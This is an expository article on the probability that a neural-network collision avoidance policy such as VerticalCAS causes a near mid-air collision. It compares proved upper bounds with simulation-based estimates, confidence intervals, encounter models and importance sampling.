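# Bounding the probability of a near mid-air collision under a neural network policy: formal guarantees and sampled estimates

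## The aircraft, the neural network and the model of an encounter

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and, when another aircraft comes dangerously close, gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb" or "do not descend". It is the last layer of protection against a collision, after airspace design and air traffic control, and it matters most in the final minute before two aircraft would meet. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up instructions in a large table that a computer optimized in advance. Researchers have since trained neural networks to approximate such tables using far less memory.

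A network of this sort will sometimes fail to keep two aircraft apart, and anyone who wants to fly with it has to know how often. Simulating many encounters and counting the failures gives an estimate. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every situation in a stated region, can give an upper bound. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) computed such a bound for VerticalCAS, an open-source collision avoidance system. Estimates and bounds both depend on a definition of failure and on assumptions about how the aircraft move.

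### What counts as a failure

The failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues trace these distances to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. People with first-hand knowledge of that study told them that the size of the aircraft due to carry TCAS was one of the main considerations. Incident reports instead define an NMAC as a separation of less than 500 ft, with no separate vertical limit, so counts of reported and simulated NMACs are not comparable.

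Analysts count NMACs instead of collisions partly because collisions are so rare. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet transports at about one collision in 650 million flight hours. NMACs are also easier to simulate, because they depend only on the distance between two points, whereas detecting a collision requires the shape of each aircraft. The same review puts the probability that an NMAC results in a collision below 0.1. That figure is an average over encounters between crewed aircraft, so the probability could be higher for a particular geometry. Regulators also use NMACs in their standard safety metric, the risk ratio, which compares the probability of an NMAC with and without the system.

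### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical framework for sequences of decisions with uncertain results. The *ownship* is the aircraft that carries the system, and the *intruder* is the aircraft it must avoid. A *state* is a short list of quantities that describes the encounter at one moment. In the versions of ACAS X that give vertical instructions, these quantities are the altitude difference, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time until the two are horizontally close, and the last instruction given. The *actions* are the advisories, the instructions the system can issue each second.

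For each state $s$ and advisory $a$, the *transition probabilities* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible state $s'$ one second later. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) illustrates this with a grid of boxes, with altitude on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal axis. A climb advisory usually takes the ownship up one box in the next second, but sometimes two boxes or none. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and advisory, so the state must include the previous advisory if the designers want to penalize a sudden switch from "climb" to "descend".

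A *policy* is a rule that assigns an advisory to every state. To compare policies the designers attach a reward $R(s,a)$ to each step, in practice a set of penalties: a very large one for an NMAC, and small ones for alerting the pilot, reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent. The best policy maximizes the expected total. A computer finds it by working out a score $Q(s,a)$ for every state and advisory from the Bellman equation,

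$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The score is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the encounter goes next, assuming the best advisory from then on. The policy picks the advisory with the highest score, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$.

The computation, known as dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet horizontally. At that moment, they are either too close vertically or not. One second earlier, the score of each advisory is a weighted average of the values just found, and the same step then gives the scores for each earlier second. This accounts for every possible path without listing any of them. For the early version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described, the computation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced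 a table of about 300 MB.

The result is a compromise between safety and avoiding unnecessary alerts. In a simplified example from the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, the best choice in the last seconds before a collision is to give no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent could still prevent it and an alert carries a penalty. In flight, noisy sensors leave the true state uncertain, so ACAS X averages the scores over a weighted set of likely states. The analysis of VerticalCAS omits this step and gives the network the exact state.

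### From a table to a network

The reason to use a neural network is to save storage. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for horizontal maneuvers scores five advisories at each of 120 million grid points, which makes 600 million numbers. These take up more than 2 GB, even after engineers downsampled the original table by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, considered this too large for certified avionics. Modern hardware could hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and they estimated that the older equipment could hold a representation smaller than 120 MB. Their network needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

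Julian and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the table's scores, not just the winning advisory, because ACAS X needs the scores to handle uncertain states and multiple intruders. In many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. The researchers therefore penalized the network more heavily for undervaluing the best advisory or overvaluing any other. With that penalty, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories in 90 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 72 to 74 percent with an ordinary squared error. In simulated encounters it beat the table on most measures, which they attribute to the network smoothing out artifacts of the grid.

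The network imitates the original table well but does not always agree with it. An inspector can read the table entry by entry, but the network computes scores for any point in a continuous space, so checking a finite number of points does not establish what it advises between them.

### VerticalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, released VerticalCAS because parts of the ACAS X family were still under development and not public. They call it a "notional" example, inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa, the variant for large crewed aircraft. VerticalCAS is a research system, so findings about its networks do not describe the certified ACAS Xa, which uses a table. The European Union (2025) adopted rules that allow ACAS Xa as an alternative to the existing collision avoidance logic on turbine-powered aeroplanes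 that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers.

In the 2021 study the state of VerticalCAS has five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| $\dot h_0$ | vertical rate of the ownship | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| $\dot h_1$ | vertical rate of the intruder | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| $\tau$ | time until the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally | 0 to 40 s |
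| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | previous advisory | one of nine |

The limit of 100 ft/s is 6,000 ft/min. The variable $\tau$ (tau) replaces the ranges, headings and speeds of the horizontal geometry with a single countdown. In the model, an NMAC is therefore an altitude difference of less than 100 ft when $\tau$ reaches zero.

VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the system selects the network that matches the last advisory, enters the other four variables, receives a score for each of the nine advisories and issues the one with the highest score. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces any negative number with zero. The last step is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Together, the nine networks contain 26,631 weights and constants.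 The 2019 table they replace holds nine scores for each of 36.4 million states, or more than 300 million numbers.

Several systems are called VerticalCAS, and their results are not interchangeable. The 2019 networks had only three numerical inputs, because Julian and Kochenderfer studied intruders in level flight and left out the intruder's vertical rate. Those networks took up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a benchmark for verification software, also has three inputs but uses 20 units per layer and a different set of pilot responses.

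### How the aircraft move

The dynamics model is the set of assumed probabilities for each next state. For VerticalCAS it advances in steps of one second, the rate at which the system issues advisories. Write $\ddot h_0$ and $\ddot h_1$ for the vertical accelerations of the ownship and the intruder. The altitude difference one second later, $h'$, is the present one plus the distance that the intruder climbs, minus the distance that the ownship climbs:

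$$h' = h + \left(\dot h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_1\right) - \left(\dot h_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_0\right)$$

Each aircraft's vertical rate changes by its acceleration, so $\dot h_0$ becomes $\dot h_0 + \ddot h_0$, and likewise for the intruder. The countdown $\tau$ falls by one, and the network's latest advisory becomes the new $a_{\text{prev}}$.

This is ordinary motion under constant acceleration, and the time step disappears from the formulas because it equals one. All the chance is in the two accelerations. The intruder does not react to the ownship. It accelerates at $-g/8$, 0 or $+g/8$ with equal probability, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 ft/s². The ownship's acceleration depends on the previous advisory:

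| Previous advisory | Ownship acceleration and its probability |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict (no threat at present) | none (34%), down $g/3$ (33%), up $g/3$ (33%) |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | down $g/3$ (50%), down $g/2$ (30%), up $g/3$ (20%) |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | up $g/3$ (50%), up $g/2$ (30%), down $g/3$ (20%) |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min; to at least 2,500 ft/min | down $g/2.5$ (50%), down $g/2$ (30%), up $g/3$ (20%) |
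| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min; to at least 2,500 ft/min | up $g/2.5$ (50%), up $g/2$ (30%), down $g/3$ (20%) |

The nine advisories thus produce only five distinct responses. In the 2019 version, the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft reaches the required rate, which distinguishes "do not climb" from "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more", but the 2021 description has no such rule.

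Two features of the model make collisions harder for the network to avoid. The ownship responds to the previous advisory, so every instruction takes effect a second late. And after any advisory other than "clear of conflict", the ownship has a 20 percent chance, each second, of accelerating the wrong way. Pilots do sometimes act against an advisory. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS advised one crew to climb, but the pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend and hit an aircraft whose pilot was obeying TCAS. Still, a 20 percent chance every second is a pessimistic way to represent this, and Katz and colleagues call the 2021 model conservative.

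For example, suppose one second remains ($\tau = 1$), both aircraft are in level flight, the intruder is 104 ft above the ownship, and the previous advisory was to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The ownship accelerates downward with probability 0.8, in which case the gap grows to at least 107 ft and there is no NMAC. If it instead accelerates upward at $g/3$, it rises 5.4 ft, and the gap closes to 98.6 ft if the intruder holds its altitude. The intruder's acceleration can shift that by 2 ft either way, to 96.6 or 100.6 ft. Two of these three equally likely results are NMACs, so the probability of failure is 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.13.

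The network's current advisory does not affect this probability, because it would act only in the following second, but the previous advisory does. If that advisory had been "clear of conflict", the same arithmetic would give 0.22, and if it had been "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", 0.63. A good policy lowers the probability, but no choice of previous advisory brings it to zero from this state.

Three accelerations for each aircraft make nine combinations a second, so a 40-second encounter has about $10^{38}$ possible sequences from a single starting state. Katz and colleagues argue in the 2021 study that when a model lets the accelerations vary this widely, some unlucky sequence is likely to end in a collision. An analysis that checks only whether an NMAC is possible would then label the system unsafe, even if that sequence had a probability of one in a billion. The useful quantity is the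 failure probability, which is the probability, under the dynamics model, that an encounter starting in a given state ends in an NMAC when the ownship follows the policy. It doesn't account for how often real aircraft get into that state. To estimate that, analysts need an encounter model, a probability distribution over real encounters that they usually fit to radar data.

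## What a guarantee claims and what an estimate claims

An encounter can start in an enormous number of states, each with its own failure probability. If someone reports that a network "fails in at most 6 percent of encounters", the figure could apply to every state, to one state, or to an average over many. Analysts therefore have to specify which they mean before they compute anything.

### The failure probability as a function

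Fix the policy $\pi$ and the dynamics model $T$, and write $p(s)$ for the probability that an encounter starting in state $s$ eventually reaches an NMAC. If $s$ is already an NMAC, $p(s) = 1$. If $\tau$ has reached zero and the aircraft are at least 100 ft apart vertically, the encounter has ended safely and $p(s) = 0$. For every other state,

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p(s').$$

The failure probability now is the average of the failure probabilities one second later, weighted by how likely each next state is. Katz and colleagues start from this recursion in the 2021 study. It resembles the Bellman equation, but without penalties for alerts and without a maximum, because the policy has already fixed the advisory. In VerticalCAS the sum has nine terms. The 0.13 worked out earlier, for an intruder 104 ft above with one second left, was $p(s)$ for a single state.

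The word "eventually" can mislead, since a system that runs forever may have endless chances to fail. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, therefore includes a limit on the number of steps in its general definition, and that limit may be infinite. There is no need to choose a limit for VerticalCAS, because an encounter that starts at $\tau = 40$ ends after 40 steps.

Once the policy and the model are fixed, $p(s)$ is a definite number, unknown only because nobody can add up the probabilities of $10^{38}$ sequences one by one. But it is definite only if the model gives a probability to everything that can happen. Suppose an analyst is willing to say only that the intruder accelerates at somewhere between $-g/8$ and $+g/8$, and not which values are likelier. Then the model determines only the highest and lowest possible values of $p(s)$. Plain simulation cannot handle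 that case, as the overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) points out, because a simulator needs probabilities to draw from.

### Three claims about $p$

A guarantee names a set of starting states $S_0$ and a number $u$:

$$\text{for every } s \text{ in } S_0, \quad p(s) \le u.$$

For the full VerticalCAS model, $S_0$ contains every state at $\tau = 40$ and $u$ is 0.0605. This guarantee covers only encounters that start in $S_0$, so it does not apply to one that begins at $\tau = 15$, as can happen when the intruder suddenly turns toward the ownship. No guarantee with $u$ below 1 can cover the whole state space, because some of its states are already NMACs.

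The simplest estimate is for one chosen state $s_0$. An analyst simulates the encounter many times from $s_0$ and counts the NMACs. The analyst can then claim, at a confidence level of, say, 95 percent, that $p(s_0)$ lies between two values $l$ and $r$. Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of a range of starting states to compare with their bounds.

The other common estimate concerns an average. Here the analyst draws each starting state at random from a distribution $D$, which usually comes from an encounter model, and simulates what follows. The quantity of interest is

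$$\bar p = \sum_s D(s)\, p(s),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the states are continuous. The claim is again an interval with a confidence level. This is the usual way to test collision avoidance systems in simulation, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues. Encounter models also describe how the aircraft move after the start. An average computed with such a model rests on different dynamics from the VerticalCAS guarantee, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

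The confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If many teams repeated the same study with fresh random encounters, a 95 percent procedure would give at least 95 percent of them an interval containing the true probability, whatever that probability is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews the software that verification researchers use for such estimates and finds that many tools produce wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence level allows. A common reason is that the method reaches 95 percent only on average over all possible true values and falls short for some of them.

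| | Guarantee | Estimate at one state | Estimate of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | $p(s) \le u$ for every $s$ in $S_0$ | $l \le p(s_0) \le r$ | $l \le \bar p \le r$ |
| Confidence level | none needed | for example 95% | for example 95% |
| Starting states covered | all of $S_0$ | $s_0$ only | the mixture $D$, but no particular state |
| What the analyst assumes | the dynamics model | the dynamics model; independent simulations | the dynamics model; independent simulations; the distribution $D$ |
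| How the claim can be false | a mistake in the proof or the software | an unlucky sample, or a mistake in the software | an unlucky sample, or a mistake in the software |

The last row does not include a wrong dynamics model. All three claims are about the model, so they can be true even if real aircraft behave differently. Neither more simulations nor a tighter proof would reveal the discrepancy.

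A "probabilistic guarantee" may be either kind of claim, so the reader has to check whether the method uses random sampling. Katz and colleagues use "probabilistic safety guarantees" to mean a proved bound on a probability, with no sampling and no confidence level. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) contrasts "formal" with "probabilistic" verification, and its probabilistic category includes methods that sample trajectories and attach a confidence level to the result.

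### The bound, the confidence level and the hourly rate

A statement that a system is safe "with 99 percent confidence" doesn't indicate how often the system fails unless it includes a bound on the failure probability. An analyst could be 99 percent confident that this probability is below one in a million, or that it is below one half.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, describe sampled guarantees as having "two layers of probability", one for accuracy and one for confidence. They used simulated trajectories of the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, to draw a region that should contain the system's state at a later time, then tested the region on 1,500 new trajectories. At a confidence level of 99.9999999 percent, their upper bound on the probability that a new trajectory ends outside the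 region was 0.0226, averaged over 50 trials. With 15,000 test trajectories, the bound fell to 0.0073 at the same confidence level. Mistaking the confidence level for the probability that a trajectory ends inside the region would understate the first bound by a factor of about 20 million.

Aviation regulators generally use another number, a rate per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on equipment failures in large airplanes, defines this rate as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. For catastrophic failure conditions, the rate must be on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less.

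It is tempting to set the VerticalCAS bound of 0.0605 beside that $10^{-9}$ and conclude that the network misses the target by a factor of 60 million. But the bound is a probability of an NMAC per encounter, for the worst starting state, while the target is a rate of catastrophic failures per hour. To get from the probability to an hourly rate of NMACs, an analyst has to know how often encounters happen:

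$$\text{NMACs per flight hour} = \text{encounters per flight hour} \times \bar p.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft has one encounter in every 100 flight hours and that all encounters begin in $S_0$. The guarantee then implies at most 0.0605/100, or about 0.0006, NMACs per hour, which is about one every 1,650 hours. This rate would be alarming as a forecast, but it is only a weak upper limit because it treats every encounter as though it began in the worst possible state. Converting it to a collision rate would also require the share of NMACs in which the aircraft hit each other.

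### Worst case against average

That calculation used a bound on the worst state to limit an average, which is always legitimate. If $p(s) \le u$ throughout $S_0$, and every encounter starts in $S_0$, then

$$\bar p = \sum_s D(s)\, p(s) \;\le\; u \sum_s D(s) = u.$$

The argument works for any distribution $D$, so an analyst with a guarantee does not need an encounter model to bound the average, and the bound still holds if traffic patterns change. If a fraction $\delta$ of encounters starts outside $S_0$, the average is at most $u + \delta$.

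The average failure probability limits how common dangerous starting states can be, but it does not bound the failure probability in the worst one. If the average is $\bar p$, at most a fraction $\bar p / c$ of encounters can start in states where the failure probability is $c$ or more. With an average of 0.000001, for example, at most one encounter in 10,000 can start in a state with a failure probability of 0.01 or more.

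Take a policy that always fails when an encounter starts in some small region $B$, and never fails anywhere else. Suppose one encounter in a million starts in $B$. The average failure probability is

$$\bar p = 0.000001 \times 1 + 0.999999 \times 0 = 0.000001.$$

Any guarantee that covers $B$ must have $u = 1$, the worst value there is. Now suppose a team simulates a million encounters, drawn at random. The probability that every one of them misses $B$ is

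$$(1 - 0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

So the team has a better than one in three chance of seeing no failures at all from a policy that is certain to fail in $B$. It would need about three million encounters to have a 95 percent chance of sampling $B$ at least once.

The team's estimate need not be wrong. After a million encounters without a failure, a valid method gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.000003 on the average, and the true average is below that. This example also shows why Budde and colleagues reject the textbook method, the Wald interval. When a sample contains no failures, the interval shrinks to the single value zero, but the true average is not zero. This happens in 37 percent of repetitions, so the 95 percent interval contains the true average at most 63 percent of the time.

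Whether $B$ matters depends on what the number is used for. Someone predicting the total number of NMACs across a fleet can reasonably treat $B$ as negligible. But $B$ would matter if it were the geometry of two parallel approaches at one airport, because the same crews would meet it repeatedly. A change of routes could also raise the share of encounters in $B$ from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average NMAC probability would then rise a thousandfold, to 0.001, with no change to the network. The earlier estimate does not account for this because it applies only to the old mixture of encounters.

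Researchers can search for regions like $B$ deliberately instead of waiting for random encounters to land there. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a second model to approximate $p(s)$, the probability of failure given the starting conditions, and uses its predictions to choose what to simulate. In two sets of experiments, this method found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples. A search that finds no failures may still have looked in the wrong places.

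### What an upper bound cannot show

The bound $p(s) \le 1$ holds for every policy, even a perfect one. A high upper bound may mean that the policy is dangerous, or only that the analysis was too coarse to prove a tighter bound. In a simplified version of VerticalCAS, Katz and colleagues first obtained a bound of 1.0, then lowered it to 0.0268 by refining the analysis. The network and the dynamics were unchanged, so the true failure probabilities were already at most 0.0268 when the bound was 1.0.

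Simulation can provide evidence that the failure probability is high, which an upper bound cannot provide however much computing time goes into it. If the team in the example hits $B$ once, it can restart the simulation from that exact state, and the policy will fail again every time. Ten failures in ten runs show, at 95 percent confidence, that $p(s_0)$ is at least 0.74.

A single simulated NMAC proves only that $p(s_0)$ is above zero and that the modelled system can fail in this way. Engineers can replay the sequence of states and advisories to look for the cause, which may not be the network's choice of advisory. Because the modelled ownship sometimes accelerates the wrong way, some encounters will end in an NMAC under any policy. A fair comparison is between the network's failure probability and the lowest that any policy could achieve from the same state, which *Towards Responsible AI*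 also defines. In the earlier example with one second left, that minimum is the full 0.13.

Some formal methods also return specific examples of failure. Marzari and colleagues explain that a solver that searches for an input on which the network breaks a rule will return one if it exists, whereas a method that computes conservative bounds may neither prove nor refute the rule. Even a conservative bound can lead engineers to a fault if they investigate why it is so high. Early in their work, Katz and colleagues found through their analysis an error in the bounds of the process that generated the network's policy. They say the error would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

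## Estimating the probability by simulation

Estimating how often a system fails on average requires many realistic encounters. Radar recordings alone are not enough because they contain very few NMACs, so analysts fit an encounter model to the recordings and draw new encounters from it, often millions at a time.

### Building an encounter model

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research center, built one such model for the FAA from aircraft tracks recorded by more than 120 radars. Software searched nine months of tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to matter, and found 411,867 encounters (*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The first US model, from the 1980s, used 1,683 encounters (*A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace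 System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008).

For each encounter, the software extracted 16 variables, including the altitude band, the speed, vertical rate and turn rate of each aircraft, their approach angle, and their distance at the closest point. These variables depend on one another. Aircraft rarely combine a fast turn with a fast climb, for example, so drawing each variable independently would produce unrealistic flights. But estimating a probability for every combination of values would require far more data than the radars collected.

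A Bayesian network is a compromise between these extremes. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows mark direct dependencies. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given only the values of the variables that point to it. If the arrows into "vertical rate in the next second" come from the present vertical rate, the altitude band and the class of airspace, the researchers fill its table by counting how often each new rate followed each combination of those three. In a related model of aircraft flying without air traffic control, a network with every possible arrow would have 7,651,840 parameters and one with no arrows would have 16. Kochenderfer and colleagues scored candidate networks by how well the radar data supported them and chose one with 9,296 parameters.

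The software generates an encounter by drawing a starting situation from one network and each second's changes in vertical rate and turn rate from another. It then shifts and rotates the two tracks so that the aircraft pass each other at the angle and distance it has drawn. The resulting tracks are the paths the pilots would fly without a collision avoidance system. The simulator then adds the system, its sensors and the pilots' responses, and the aircraft leave these paths when an advisory arrives.

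The same data supply the encounter rate needed to convert a probability per encounter into an hourly rate. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated this rate at about one encounter every 48 flight hours, although many of these encounters are harmless. The model describes crewed aircraft in US airspace in 2007 and 2008, without reference to particular airports or routes. The researchers also removed formation flights and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways from the data. If a network always failed on parallel approaches, as in the earlier example, simulations with this model could easily miss the failure.

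### From a count of NMACs to an interval

The analyst simulates $n$ independent encounters, counts the $k$ that end in an NMAC, and estimates $p$ as $\hat p = k/n$. Here $p$ stands for either the single-state probability $p(s_0)$ or the average $\bar p$, because the interval is calculated the same way for both.

The Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of every possible count. Its upper limit $u$ is the failure probability at which a count of $k$ or lower would have only a small probability $\alpha$:

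$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is a one-sided 95 percent limit. If the true probability were above $u$, fewer than 5 percent of studies would see $k$ or fewer failures. The lower limit is found the same way, using the probability of $k$ or more failures. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows 2.5 percent on each side.

Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and more general. It limits how far the average of $n$ independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to fall below its true mean:

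$$\Pr(p \ge \hat p + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\alpha$ gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, which the analyst adds to the estimate.

If 1,000 runs produce no NMACs, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to $(1-u)^{1000} = 0.05$, so the one-sided 95 percent limit is about 0.003. Hoeffding's limit is $\sqrt{\ln 20/2000}$, or about 0.039, which is 13 times higher. With five NMACs in 1,000 runs, the two-sided intervals are 0.0016 to 0.0116 by Clopper–Pearson and 0 to 0.048 by Hoeffding. Both methods are valid, but Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for a failure probability near one half, where counts vary most, and it does not shrink when failures are rare. Hoeffding's method is useful when the results are not simply "NMAC" or "no NMAC", as with the weighted results discussed below.

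None of these formulas depends on the number of state variables. A thousand failure-free runs give a limit of 0.003 whether the state has five variables or five hundred. The simulator can therefore include noisy sensors, slow pilots, turning aircraft and the complete avionics software, and the tester does not need to know how that software works.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results for a prototype of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters. On about 6 million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, the NMAC probability was 0.000174. If all the encounters were weighted equally, this would correspond to about 1,039 NMACs and a 95 percent interval of 0.000164 to 0.000185, or about 6 percent either way. The probability was 0.000363 on a set of 75 million encounters and 0.0187 on a set of 100,000,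 more than 100 times the first figure. The software was the same each time, so the choice of encounters affected the estimate far more than sampling error did.

A valid interval also requires the team to fix the number of runs in advance. A team that stops whenever the count looks good will report limits that are too low. Reusing encounters causes a similar problem. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS X spent 15 months tuning it, alternating between simulated evaluations and adjustments. If developers adjust a system until it does well on one batch of encounters, it will fail less often on that batch than on new encounters, so the final estimate needs a fresh batch.

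### Very small probabilities

When there are no failures, the 95 percent limit is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. To show that a failure probability is below one in a billion, a team needs about three billion failure-free runs. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would need $1.5 \times 10^{18}$. The same rule applies to road tests. Koopman and Wagner (2016) estimate in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that New York taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015. Showing that a self-driving car does at least as well would take about 400 million miles without such a crash, assuming the test miles are representative.

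Even three billion runs may not be enough. If the true probability is exactly one in a billion, the team has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and its limit will then be higher than one in a billion. The chance of seeing no failures rises to 74 percent only if the true probability is about one in ten billion.

Measuring a small probability takes more runs than showing that it is below some limit. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is

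$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

*Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) uses this formula to show that a precision of 10 percent at $p = 10^{-7}$ takes about a billion runs. At $p = 10^{-9}$ it takes 100 billion.

The simulator's speed determines whether that is practical. In 2008, Lincoln Laboratory's computing cluster could simulate several million full encounters in a matter of hours. At a million encounters an hour, three billion would take about four months. The VerticalCAS model needs much less computation. Each advisory takes 2,825 multiplications, so three billion encounters of 40 seconds take about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes.

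### Trying to cover every starting state

Simulations take so little compute that a team might try to match the formal guarantee, which covers every state in $S_0$. Suppose it chooses a million starting states, runs 1,000 simulations from each, and never sees an NMAC. For each state, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of an NMAC is 0.003. But the team cannot be 95 percent confident that all million limits hold at once, because each has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

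The union bound solves this. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the errors are related. To keep the total at 0.05, the team allows each state an error probability of $0.05/1{,}000{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$. The limit for every state becomes

$$u = 1 - \left(5 \times 10^{-8}\right)^{1/1000} \approx 0.017.$$

Covering a million states instead of one raises the limit less than sixfold, because the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 5,600 runs from each state would bring the limit back to 0.003. If some runs end in NMACs, the team applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to each count with the same small $\alpha$.

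The harder problem is that the simulation doesn't test the states between the million points. At $\tau = 40$, a VerticalCAS state has three continuous variables and one of nine previous advisories, so an even grid of a million points has about 48 values of each continuous variable. Neighboring points are about 330 ft apart in altitude and 4 ft/s apart in vertical rate. Over 40 seconds, a difference of 4 ft/s changes an aircraft's altitude by 160 ft. Two neighboring points could both lead to a comfortable miss while a state between them leads to an NMAC.

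A finer grid narrows the gap but cannot close it on its own, because the failure probability can jump between nearby states. In the earlier example with one second left, an intruder 104 ft above the ownship gave a failure probability of 0.13. At 103 ft it is 0.20, because one more combination of accelerations leaves the aircraft less than 100 ft apart. The network adds larger jumps wherever its advisory changes. Two almost identical states a second earlier could receive opposite advisories, and in the same example the failure probability was 0.13 if the previous advisory was to descend and 0.63 if it was to climb.

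If the team draws its million starting states at random from $S_0$, instead of from a grid, and again sees no failures, it can say with 95 percent confidence that states with a failure probability above about 0.017 occupy at most four millionths of $S_0$. The network could still always fail in a region that small.

### Importance sampling

Most simulated encounters are harmless, so plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on cases that reveal little. Importance sampling draws dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then gives each one less weight in the average. Let $x$ stand for a whole encounter, including every random acceleration. Let $m(x)$ be its probability under the encounter model and $q(x)$ its probability under the distribution that the team actually samples. With $f(x) = 1$ for an NMAC and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

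$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{m(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If the team draws some kind of encounter 100 times too often, it gives each one a weight of 1/100. The estimate is unbiased (its average over many studies equals the true probability) as long as $q$ gives some probability to every encounter that could end in an NMAC.

Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest changing only the miss distances in the Lincoln Laboratory model. In their example, 95 percent of the sampled encounters pass within 500 ft horizontally, and 18 percent within 100 ft vertically. About 17 percent would be NMACs if nobody took avoiding action, so many more of the runs test the system.

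Suppose that close crossings make up 0.1 percent of real encounters, and a team draws them half the time. Each close crossing has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the team sees 200 NMACs in 10,000 runs, all in close crossings, it estimates

$$\hat p = \frac{200 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 0.00004,$$

with a standard error of 7 percent. Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs for that precision.

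That error figure depends on ordinary encounters being safe. The other 5,000 or so runs were ordinary encounters, and none ended in an NMAC, but each has a weight of about 2, so a single NMAC among them would have added 0.0002, five times the whole estimate. These runs show only that the failure probability in ordinary encounters is below about 0.0006. Without another reason to think these encounters are safe, the team's 95 percent upper limit should be at least 0.0006, 15 times its estimate.

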